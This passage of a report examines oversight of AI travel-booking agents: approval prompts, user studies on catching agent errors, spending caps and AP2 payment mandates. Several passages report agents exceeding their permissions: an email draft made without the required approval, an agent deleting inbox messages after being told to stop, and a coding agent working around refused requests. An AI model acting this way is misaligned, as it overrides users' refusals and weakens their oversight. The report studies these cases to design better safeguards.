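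Tougher requirements at higher levels of autonomy are easier to justify. ARC calls for more rigorous controls as autonomy rises, and Feng and colleagues suggest testing long-term planning more strictly when users only approve or observe. The approval rule gives a rough idea of how much stricter the requirements should be. An agent that gets 5% of flight purchases wrong, with a review that catches half of those errors, costs the couple as much as an unattended agent that gets 2.8% wrong. So an agent that is barely good enough with approval must cut its error rate to little more than half its current level before it can work without approval. If reviews catch more errors, the unattended agent has to be even more accurate.

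According to Anthropic's summary, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. Feng and colleagues think the risks of full autonomy outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors can build up over many steps when nobody can intervene. They allow for exceptions, such as a closed test environment or work so complex that a user would only add mistakes, but a trip to New Orleans fits neither description.

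The case for letting an agent act alone is stronger when the user can't answer in time. Suppose the airline cancels the couple's flight home at 3 a.m., and waiting until they wake carries a 40% chance of losing the last seats and paying $200 for another night. Waiting costs $80 on average. If a replacement costs $260 and can't be refunded, having the couple review it is worth only $6.50, so the agent should buy it. Few travellers seem to want this. In a survey by the travel assistance company Global Rescue, 79% were uncomfortable with AI booking flights or hotels without approval. TravelPulse's *Why Experienced Travelers Say 'No' to Autonomous AI Booking* adds that only about 22% were comfortable with automatic rebooking after a disruption, though the question didn't mention the risk of losing the last seat. The couple could agree to this one exception in advance, with a price limit, and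 keep the approval step for everything else.

At the other extreme, an agent that asks about everything hardly saves any work. If the New Orleans job takes 40 searches and each approval takes attention worth $2, the couple spend $80 worth of attention approving searches that the agent could repeat for free. They may also be approving requests without reading them by the time the agent asks about flights, a risk that Feng and colleagues describe as rubber-stamping. Anthropic argues on similar grounds against rules that would make people approve every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits." Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding that friction, but it is surely right about searches and comparisons.

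Its preferred alternative is for people to be able to step in when it matters. For code, that can mean watching the agent work. But a payment goes through in seconds, and the couple could stop it only if they were looking at the screen at that moment. For the non-refundable flights, being able to step in means having the agent pause before it pays.

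## Whether users catch mistakes when they review plans and approve actions

A pause before payment protects the New Orleans couple only if they notice when something is wrong. The approval rule was based on a guess that a review catches half of all errors. In experiments where people supervised an agent that made mistakes, the share they caught ranged from a few per cent to about three quarters, depending on the kind of mistake and what the screen showed them.

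### Plans that looked fine

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out one action at a time. Some people could rewrite, add, delete or split steps in the plan, while others had to accept it. Separately, some reviewed each action and could correct or replace it, while for others the agent carried out the plan without stopping for review. Combining these conditions gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

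| Task | Starting plan | No involvement | Edited plan only | Reviewed actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Good | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
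| Plan a week in Japan | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The percentages are the share of people who ended up with a correct result. The averages don't differ significantly, so involving people made no reliable difference overall, though it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

He and colleagues also asked everyone, yes or no, whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and scored the answers like this:

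calibrated trust = share of answers that trust a good plan + share that distrust a flawed one

The four groups averaged scores of 50% or 51%. Someone who trusted every plan would score 50%, since three were good and three were flawed. People who couldn't edit the plans trusted the good ones 81–97% of the time and the flawed ones 79–97% of the time, so whether they trusted a plan was almost unrelated to whether it was good.

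That result probably overstates how gullible people were, because some of the flaws were technical. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step. A tutorial had explained the format, but the plan would make sense to most readers. The flawed credit card plan still led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so people had some reason to trust it.

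The Japan trip is a fairer test, and closer to the New Orleans job. The plan was good, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request and arranged hotels around it. It got the trip right 6% of the time on its own and 23% of the time when people reviewed each action. Editing the plan didn't help because the mistake came later. Of the people who reviewed every action, 77% still got the wrong trip, even though their written instructions contained everything they needed to catch the mistake. Among people who left everything to the agent, the trust scores imply that at least 57% believed in a wrong result.

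Editing could also spoil a good plan. On the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time alone and 75% of the time when people edited the plan and then let it run. Across the study, people deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times, so some may have removed steps that the agent needed.

Users who took part in planning found the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and those who took part in execution found it took more effort. Taking part also lowered users' confidence, but it didn't make them better at judging when to trust the agent at either stage.

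Approving a good plan doesn't guarantee a correct result either. The result was wrong in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan got full marks. About half of those failures came from a wrong detail in an action, such as an incorrect date or account. In nearly all the rest, the agent failed to produce a usable action. The couple should therefore compare the checkout page with their request, even if they have approved the itinerary.

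### Whether newer agents are easier to check

That study used a 2024-generation agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo. Current agents seldom fail to produce a usable action, so many of the failures He and colleagues recorded would no longer happen. Users have also had two more years of practice, but that may not help much. In the same study, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the result was correct.

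Better agents also leave fewer mistakes to find, and the remaining ones may be harder to see. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 36 people who knew Python and a coding agent would notice defects. The researchers planted the defects, so the results don't depend on how good the model was. People readily noticed defects that made an automatic check fail, but they missed 43 of 71 that passed the check and broke a less obvious requirement. In 34 of those misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

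People who caught a silent defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, including the time to fix it, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after people had seen how their earlier work turned out. A visible failure may also make people more attentive, but only briefly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these samples are small. A couple who caught a booking agent's mistake on their last trip may have relaxed again by this one.

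In a travel booking, a silent defect could be a neat itinerary with two hotel nights instead of three. Dates are easier to check than code, so travellers might catch more mistakes than these programmers did. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the results. People spending their own $1,200 have more reason to read carefully than people earning a bonus of five pence per correct result. But half the plans He and colleagues showed were flawed. If only one real booking in twenty is wrong, a user who has approved the last nineteen without trouble has little reason to look closely at the next.

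If the couple catch only 23% of errors, reviewing the non-refundable flights is still worth their time, but more than three quarters of the expected loss remains. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervising agents while they work, because reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch their errors. In the Japan task, people did review the agent's actions as it worked, and most still missed the wrong itinerary.

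### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

Besides getting details wrong, an agent can overreach by doing something the user didn't ask for, such as adding travel insurance to a trip. The user can handle overreach as it happens through approval prompts, where the agent pauses and asks the user to allow or refuse a single action. The user can also set standing rules in advance that allow a kind of action, require the agent to ask first, or forbid it. Rules should be safer, because people write them calmly and without an offer in front of them.

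Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested that idea on 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting email to booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the assigned work and seven were overreach. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a language model reviewed the actions first and sent doubtful ones to the user. The third group set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

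People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those with model review and 39.6% for those with standing rules only. After adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

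The standing rules did so badly because most of them only required the agent to ask first. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". When the agent asked, they usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through under these rules.

| Overreach action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved after model review | Approved under an "ask" rule |
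|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

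In the model-review group, the model flagged all seven overreach actions for every user. The actions that went through did so because a person approved them.

The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never" or "allow" for that kind of action, so the people it covers may be more permissive. That could explain part of the jump from 40% to 67%, but not the overall result, which also counts the actions that "never" rules blocked automatically. Yan's design can't show why people approved more under an "ask" rule. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel that the safeguard was already in place.

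Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Someone who accepts $12 insurance may simply want it, and calling the airport does little harm. But even excluding the airport call, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%. People also sometimes went against their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked them what the agent should do in similar cases. For 56 overreach actions, the person had answered "never" but later set an "ask" rule, and they approved 24 of them.

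Some "ask" rules only looked cautious. Both private-data actions in the test were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. People couldn't have known this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Spending was harder because a blanket "never" would also have blocked the airport ride they needed. The New Orleans couple would have the same problem with "never spend money," but they could write "never buy anything we didn't ask for," which would settle the insurance question in advance. Yan suggests narrower rules like this but didn't test them.

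Standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. People who approved every action spent 142 seconds on average, or just under eight seconds per action. Those who used standing rules averaged 129 seconds, including the time to set the rules, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The study also covered only a single scripted day with no real money at stake, and its four categories were coarse. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the random assignment had ended. Without them, the gap with per-action approval widens to 25.0 points, but the standing-rules group has only 16 people.

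### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes from answering too many permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true share who read carefully is probably lower. One interviewee felt that clicking "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent.

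Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. That alone doesn't prove fatigue, because 93% of the requests may be fine and users may be approving exactly those. The reports of skimming are better evidence of fatigue.

Respondents lost interest in some requests more than others. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. A request to pay for a non-refundable ticket should get the same scrutiny, if the user can tell it apart from the other requests. Two approvals for the New Orleans trip are no burden, but if the same agent also handles the couple's email and groceries, they may already have tapped "approve" several hundred times.

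Yan proposes that an agent could notice repeated approvals and suggest a narrower standing rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a preference. Asking the user to confirm the rule partly addresses this objection, but a tired user may also approve the rule without checking it.

### Control that is weaker than it looks

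In Yan's study, people felt about equally in control under all three designs, including the one that let through the most overreach by the agent. Users' ratings of control in a product survey are therefore a poor measure of how well the product protects them.

Sometimes the product itself lacks the controls users need. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The products tended either to ask for permission constantly or to leave the decision to a language model that the user could barely see or adjust.

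Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three permission settings, "Always allow," "Blocked" and "Needs approval." Under "Needs approval," it still created an email draft without asking, and when questioned, it replied that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but a user who relies on that setting would expect a prompt. In ChatGPT's agent mode, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without the approval that ordinary ChatGPT required. They don't report trying a purchase, but Staufer and colleagues had recorded a prompt at checkout in ChatGPT Agent some months earlier. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

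Writing "ask me before paying" in the request gives even weaker protection, because the model may not follow it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. The couple can test a product's settings by having it buy something cheap and refundable before they use it to book the flights.

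An agent may also find another way to do what the user refused. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study turned down several requests from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. If the couple refuse the insurance, a booking agent could switch to a fare bundle that includes it. Their refusal needs to make clear whether they object to that one purchase or to paying for insurance at all.

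### What an approval prompt should show

People catch more mistakes when the approval prompt gives them more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompt designs with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per design. Each person judged 12 requests from an agent working on email, documents or purchasing, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor report.csv. The recipient and the tool are allowed, but the agent filled the file with raw invoices several steps earlier.

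| Prompt design | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

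Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from moving from the log to the combined statement is less certain. The adjusted difference favoured the combined statement by 7.9 points, but the interval runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, users did equally badly with both designs, approving 7 of 30 in each.

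The fuller prompts took more time and made people refuse slightly more good requests, but they look worthwhile for the New Orleans flights. With a 5% chance of error and $590 at stake, switching from the first design to the last would save about $9.09 per approval and take 17 more seconds, worth $0.14. People would also refuse about 5.5% more good purchases, so the switch pays off as long as a needless refusal costs the couple less than about $160. Real gains may be smaller, since mistakes would be much rarer than in the experiment.

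A travel budget can have a simple version of the auditor problem. The New Orleans trip costs $1,175. Separate prompts for $12 of insurance and a $25 lounge pass each look harmless, but if the couple approve both, the trip costs $1,212. They wouldn't see that from either prompt unless it showed the total for the whole trip.

A good approval prompt for a purchase would therefore contain more than the item and its price, though researchers have tested only some of the contents:

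| What the prompt shows | Why it matters | Tested in these studies? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact purchase | A summary can hide a wrong date or name | Yes, with fewer bad approvals |
| The user's own words and the earlier steps | The user can compare without relying on memory | Yes, together, with fewer bad approvals |
| The combined effect | Small steps can add up to a broken limit | Yes, but the extra gain is uncertain |
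| The all-in price and what remains of the budget | Fees and add-ons count toward the limit | No |
| Each difference from the request | The user needn't search for it | No |
| What the user can't undo | It separates the flights from a refundable room | No, though Salerno and colleagues recommend it |
| The main alternatives | Refusing is easier when there is something else to choose | No |

Hossain and colleagues nearly tested the differences. Their more detailed prompts quoted the user's instruction but deliberately left people to judge whether the action violated it.

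For the New Orleans flights, a prompt with all of this could still fit on a phone:

> **Pay the airline $602?** This covers two return tickets from Chicago to New Orleans for 5–8 March, one checked bag each, and travel insurance. **You didn't ask for the insurance**, which costs $12. The whole trip, including the hotel, taxes and fees, comes to $1,187 of your $1,200 budget. **The tickets are non-refundable** after you pay, but you can still cancel the hotel. You could instead take the same flights without insurance, for a trip total of $1,175, or an earlier outbound flight without insurance, for a trip total of $1,195.

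The item the user didn't request comes near the top because it is the one they are most likely to miss. An agent could make its own choice look better than it is by listing it beside two poor alternatives. Showing the cheapest trip that meets every condition would make that harder.

The source of these lines matters as much as their wording. An agent that has misread the budget will report that the trip is within budget. Hossain and colleagues use separate software to record what the agent did, and they quote the user's instruction word for word. A booking product could likewise take the amount from the checkout page and show it beside the couple's own sentence about the budget.

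Even then, a line such as "no differences from your request" could make people stop checking for mistakes. Hossain and colleagues raise this risk themselves and call for a test with deliberately wrong summaries. They also cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

Software can take over some of the checking. When Hossain and colleagues let their software block suspicious actions without asking anyone, one agent carried out 6 forbidden actions in 120 attempts instead of 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. The agents were small open models in scripted tests, but no design of approval prompt came near that result when people did the checking. A rule-based checker can also check budgets, dates and arrival times, so that people planning a trip can concentrate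 on things no program checks, such as whether a hotel up two flights of stairs will suit someone with a bad knee.

An approval should also apply only to the purchase shown on the screen. Hossain and colleagues recommend that the software check again if any detail changes after the user reviews it. If the fares rise while the couple are reading, the agent needs a new approval before it pays.

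## Enforcing the budget through the payment system

Telling an agent to spend at most $1,200 affects what the model writes, but it doesn't block a $1,325 card payment. GPT-5.6 was given every budget in writing in TREK and still exceeded 5.3% of them. A limit in the payment system works whatever the agent has understood, because ordinary software declines any charge above the limit.

Such a limit also catches costs that the agent couldn't have known about. *Get In, Decide, Prove* assessed 330 merchants with online stores, and the full cost could be determined from published pages for only 18, partly because the test software couldn't read enough of many sites. Users also have a reason to want a limit. On its help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google tells users that they are responsible for what its browser agent does, including unexpected purchases.

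In the approval rule, a cap lowers the possible loss (L) but not the chance of an error (p). The New Orleans couple could lose far more than the price of a trip if the agent used a credit card with a $10,000 limit. A $1,200 cap would prevent that, but they could still lose the full $1,200.

### Cards and accounts with limits

The simplest way to enforce a budget is to give the agent a card that can't spend more than that amount. A prepaid card holds only the money that the user loads onto it. A virtual card is an extra card number linked to an ordinary account, and many issuers let the user cap its spending, restrict it to one merchant or choose when it expires, though the details vary.

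| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid or virtual card with $1,200 on it | Charges above what is left | Any bad purchase that fits, such as a hotel for the wrong weekend |
| Card that works at one merchant | Purchases anywhere else | Extras from the same merchant, such as insurance or a seat upgrade |
| Card that expires on the booking deadline | New charges after that date | Everything the agent buys before it |
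| Account with no stored card | Card payments without the user | Loyalty points, store credit and rooms that the user pays for on arrival |

Suppose the couple load $1,200 onto a prepaid card, and the agent pays $590 for the flights and bags. It then tries to book the $220-a-night room, which costs $735 for three nights with taxes and fees. Only $610 is left, so the payment fails. The couple haven't overspent, but they now have non-refundable flights and no room.

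Many hotels place a hold on the guest's card at check-in, which reserves money for possible extras without taking it. If the hold is $50 a night, the couple need $150, but after a $1,175 trip the card has only $25 left. Loading another $150 in advance would let the agent spend $1,350, so it is better to show a different card at the desk. Deposits and holds can also cause problems during booking. If the agent reserves a room with a $585 hold, cancels it and looks for another, the money may stay unavailable for days. The card would then decline the second hotel, even though the couple will pay for only one.

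Other charges arrive after the trip, such as a minibar bill or a fee for damage. These may fail if the card has expired or is empty, but the couple may still owe the money. Some sellers can also collect slightly more than the amount first approved, as restaurants do when they add a tip, so a card limit isn't always exact. Refunds normally go back to the card used for the purchase, which is a reason to keep a prepaid card after it is empty.

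None of these controls checks which items the agent is buying. A $590 payment to the right airline goes through whether the tickets are for 5 March or 12 March.

### AP2 with the user present

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules that Google announced in September 2025, adds a check on what the agent is buying. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy or pay. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but merchants and payment firms can check it.

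AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers the basket and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the payment firms. When the couple are present, buying the flights works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket with the airline, and the airline signs a record of the finished checkout.
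2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface," a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model behind it.
3. The couple read the details there and approve them, which signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, typically a digital wallet. The wallet checks it and releases a payment token.
5. The agent gives the airline the token and the checkout mandate. The airline checks the mandate against its own checkout and starts the payment.
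6. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anything in the checkout changes. If the fare rises while the couple are reading, the airline's latest checkout no longer matches the hash, and the airline must refuse the old approval. Apart from this check, AP2 adds fairly little in this flow. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace it, since the user approves the finished purchase anyway.

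### AP2 when the agent buys alone

In the autonomous flow, the couple sign open mandates before the agent has a finished checkout. These contain constraints instead of a final basket and price. Each one identifies the agent's key, so no other agent can use the mandate. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it writes closed mandates for that exact purchase, signs them with its key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment firms then check the purchase against the constraints.

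| Who | What they check |
|---|---|
| Trusted surface | That the user has seen the mandates and agreed to them |
| Merchant | That the checkout is the one it created, and that the seller and items are on the user's list |
| Credential provider and, where involved, card network | That the amount, payee, card and payment date fit the user's limits |
| Merchant's payment processor | That the payment token belongs to this checkout |

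All of these checks must run in ordinary code, even if the merchant or the wallet uses a language model for other work. However, one company may play several roles. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to prove the couple's consent. They can sign with a credential from an outside issuer, or the agent's provider can sign after they approve on the provider's own screen. The provider's signature is simpler to arrange, but the merchant then relies on one company for both the agent and the proof that the couple agreed.

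### The New Orleans trip as a mandate

In plain words, the couple's mandates might read:

> Our agent may complete one checkout with the airline we have named, for one of the three return itineraries on this list for two adults, two checked bags, and nothing else. It may also complete one checkout with one of the two hotels on this list, for three nights in one of the listed rooms and nothing else. For each checkout, the agent must pay that airline or hotel at most $600, using the card we have chosen. It must pay by 6 p.m. Chicago time on 15 January 2027, when these permissions end.

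The $1,200 budget is split into two limits of $600 because AP2 seems to have no standard way to share it between an airline and a hotel. According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the agent can't use one open checkout mandate for several checkouts, so two sellers need two mandates. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a constraint for a total budget, but it covers repeated use of one payment mandate, as with a monthly order. Each open payment mandate also has to refer to its own checkout mandate.

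Two separate limits keep the total within $1,200, but they also block some trips that cost less than that. If the fares rise by 3%, the flights and bags cost $605.60 and the whole trip costs $1,190.60, but the $600 limit blocks the flight purchase. A travel site that sells the flights and the room in one checkout would avoid the problem, since a single $1,200 limit would be enough.

The mandate has no separate field for landing by 6 p.m. or for the dates of the trip. AP2's date constraint refers to the day of payment, and its only constraints on the purchase itself are a list of merchants and a list of item codes. The mandate therefore enforces the couple's travel requirements only if every code on the list belongs to a flight that meets them. The agent has to search first, then compile the list for the couple to check. If the airline issues new codes each time it quotes a fare, the list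 could soon be out of date.

Developers can define new constraints, such as a latest arrival time, but a merchant or payment firm must reject any constraint it doesn't recognise. It can then ask the agent to get the user's direct approval instead. An arrival-time constraint would therefore work only with airlines that had added it to their systems.

The checkout must contain the quantities on the item list and nothing more, so a separate $12 insurance policy would make the whole checkout fail. But the wording of the list matters. If the couple ask for two single tickets from a list of three flights, instead of one itinerary for two people, AP2's matching rule would allow one ticket on the morning flight and one on the afternoon flight.

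### How far AP2 is in use

AP2 has only recently reached a large consumer product. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 Google began letting its Gemini assistant pay through AP2 with tokens for Visa and Mastercard cards, starting in the United States. The Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users, though far fewer can currently use the payment feature. A summary by Newsroom America lists spending caps among the safeguards. Google says the agent still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

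Support for purchases made while the user is absent is less developed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* predicts that users will fully delegate purchases "in the near future," and its sample programs use simulated payment providers.

Merchants also have to take part. AP2 can run inside the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard that lets an agent find products, fill a basket and check out without custom software for each shop. According to UCP's documentation, AP2 is active only if both the merchant and the agent's platform declare support for it. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 26 sites had adopted UCP as of September 2026. That number could grow quickly, because Walmart, Target and shops on the Shopify platform are due to offer checkout through UCP, according to Google's Japanese announcement, *Universal Cart などショッピングをサポートする新たな機能の紹介*. Google also plans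 to extend UCP to hotel bookings in the United States.

For now, the New Orleans couple probably can't buy their whole trip under mandates. A capped card works almost anywhere that takes cards, so it is more practical, even though it checks less.

### Verifiable Intent and the card networks

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, turns the user's authorisation into a signed record that a bank, card network or merchant can check without relying on the agent company's logs. The record ties the user to a key, usually on their device, and states the limits they set. Each party sees only the part it needs, so the airline might see the flights and the bank the amount.

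Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which will develop them into common standards. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes them as complementary, with AP2 defining how the parties express and pass on the user's consent and Verifiable Intent proving what that consent was. They overlap, since AP2's mandates are also signed records that can serve as evidence in a dispute. But Verifiable Intent can work without AP2, which matters when a purchase goes through another checkout system.

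Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has a different purpose.

| Scheme | What it mainly provides | Would it stop a $1,325 trip? |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Rules for what an agent may buy and pay, and who checks | Yes, if the mandates limit the total and every seller takes part |
| Verifiable Intent | Proof of what the user authorised | Yes, if the parties enforce the limits in the record |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | A way for merchants to identify an agent | Not by itself |
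| Card token, as in OpenAI's wallet | Payment without showing the agent the card number | Only if the user or the issuer sets a limit |

Identifying an agent helps a merchant decide whether to deal with it, but a genuine agent from a well-known company can still make mistakes, such as booking the wrong weekend.

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants not to wait for one standard to win, because probably none will. If several standards remain in use, users would have to find out which limits apply at each shop, and a budget set in one system may not count purchases made through another.

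### Allowed but not wanted

A valid signature shows that a purchase was within the permission the user gave, but the user may still not have wanted it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* says that agent payment protocols in general produce strong evidence for the facts they sign, but not for whether the signed basket matched the person's request.

AP2's documentation presents signed mandates as the answer to agents that "hallucinate" and buy the wrong thing. This works for mistakes the agent makes after the user signs, because the purchase then conflicts with the mandate. But the agent also drafts the mandate. If the draft wrongly lists flights for 12 March and the couple don't notice before they sign, every later check will confirm the wrong trip, just as a solver confirms a mistranslated budget. The documentation also makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend, that constraints limit the harm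 from a poor choice.

Some of a user's wishes never get into the mandate. In one example from AP2's documentation, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. The standard constraints can enforce the $1,000 limit, but "close to the main stage" has to become a list of ticket codes, and the agent decides which codes count as close.

Payment limits don't cover costs charged outside the checkout either. Suppose a hotel charges $590 when the agent books and another $75 in fees at the front desk. The $590 payment goes through because it is under the $600 limit, but with $590 for the flights, the couple spend $1,255.

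An agent can also combine individually valid permissions into a purchase nobody wanted. Suppose the couple approve mandates for two possible weekends and then choose the first. If the mandates for the second are still valid, the agent could buy flights for 5 March and a room for 12 March. Each payment would have a correct signature and fit its limit, and the total could still be $1,175.

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for batches of payments. In one example, an agent has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved a replacement recipient for each but allows only one replacement in total. A cap on the total value of replacements must be at least 12 to allow the largest payment to change, but that cap also allows all three smaller payments to change. If the payer wanted to replace only the recipient of the largest payment, the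 agent could leave that recipient unchanged and replace the other three, sending all 24 units to the wrong recipients. Limiting the number of replacements to one reduces the worst case to 12 + 4 = 16 units. In larger simulated batches, this count limit reduced the worst case by 10–17% compared with the cap on value.

A count limit still leaves 16 of the 24 units at risk. The researchers prove that no rule can do better if it must allow every approved plan and has no information about which one the payer has chosen. That information removes the risk, and the New Orleans couple can supply it by cancelling the second weekend's mandates before the agent buys anything.

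### Limits that allow more than they seem to

A limit per day can look like a budget without being one. Suppose the couple expect the agent to buy the flights one day and the hotel the next, so they allow it $600 a day for a week. It could spend

7 × $600 = $4,200

which is three and a half times their budget. You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, use the same calculation to check periodic allowances in crypto wallets. They count every period that the permission touches, and this can add one more. Seven full days starting at noon on Monday touch eight calendar days, so an allowance that resets at midnight would permit $4,800. With no end date there is no total limit at all. Their tests also show that some signed permissions allow more than the buyer approved even when the visible details look right, so payment schemes have security weaknesses as well as design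 limits.

AP2 can have the same problem. Its amount range applies to each payment, so a mandate that the agent may use daily also needs a total budget. Enforcing that budget requires a running total of earlier payments, which not every product keeps. According to its documentation, FARIGATE, which checks AP2 mandates, records the total budget but doesn't yet enforce it. AP2's rules against using one mandate twice also rely partly on the agent's provider. The provider's software must not approve overlapping purchases, while payment firms are allowed but not required to reject them.

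AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, so $600 is 60000, but an example in the same document shows a maximum of 100.50. Software that read 60000 as dollars would set the limit a hundred times too high.

A user can test a product's spending limit before relying on it by setting the limit to $10 and asking the agent to make two refundable purchases of $6 each. If both go through, the limit applies to each payment, not to the total.

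## Buying in the right order and what goes wrong on the way

A spending cap stops an agent from paying too much, but it can also stop the agent halfway, with the flights paid for and no hotel booked. How much this costs the New Orleans couple depends mostly on which purchase the agent made first.

Ideally, the agent would buy the flights and the room in one step that either succeeds completely or doesn't happen at all. Databases can do this with two-phase commit, in which each system first confirms that it can carry out its part, and a coordinator signals them all to proceed only after every system has confirmed. An airline and an unrelated hotel have no coordinator, and the airline won't hold the couple's two seats at today's fare while the agent books a room. There is always a gap between the two payments, and prices can change during it.

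A travel site that sells the flights and the room as a package can hide most of this gap, because the couple pay once and the site deals with both suppliers. Otherwise, the closest thing to a promise is a room reservation with free cancellation, which fixes the price.

The more purchases a trip needs, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. Suppose each purchase has a 3% chance of falling through after the couple approve the plan. With two purchases, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.97², or about 6%. With six, it is about 17%.

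### The order that risks least

For most trips, the agent should buy the item it can't undo last:

1. Open every checkout without paying. This gives the agent the real totals and confirms that each site will let it buy.
2. Add up the all-in prices. If they exceed the limit, stop and tell the user.
3. Reserve whatever the user can cancel for free, and record when free cancellation ends.
4. Reopen the checkout for the irreversible item and add everything up again.
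5. If the total still fits, get any approval the user requires, then pay.
6. If it doesn't fit, or the payment fails, cancel the reservations and report back.

The test before every payment is

already committed + price at this checkout + latest price of everything still to buy ≤ limit

An agent that compares only the current purchase with the $1,200 budget would miss most problems, because the flights and the hotel each cost far less than that.

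The approval in step 5 should cover the whole trip. *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis on liability for booking mistakes, says an AI concierge could ask the traveller to confirm the destination, dates, number of travellers, total price and cancellation terms before a non-refundable purchase. By step 5 the hotel's price is fixed, so the total on the screen is close to what the couple will pay.

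### When the hotel price rises

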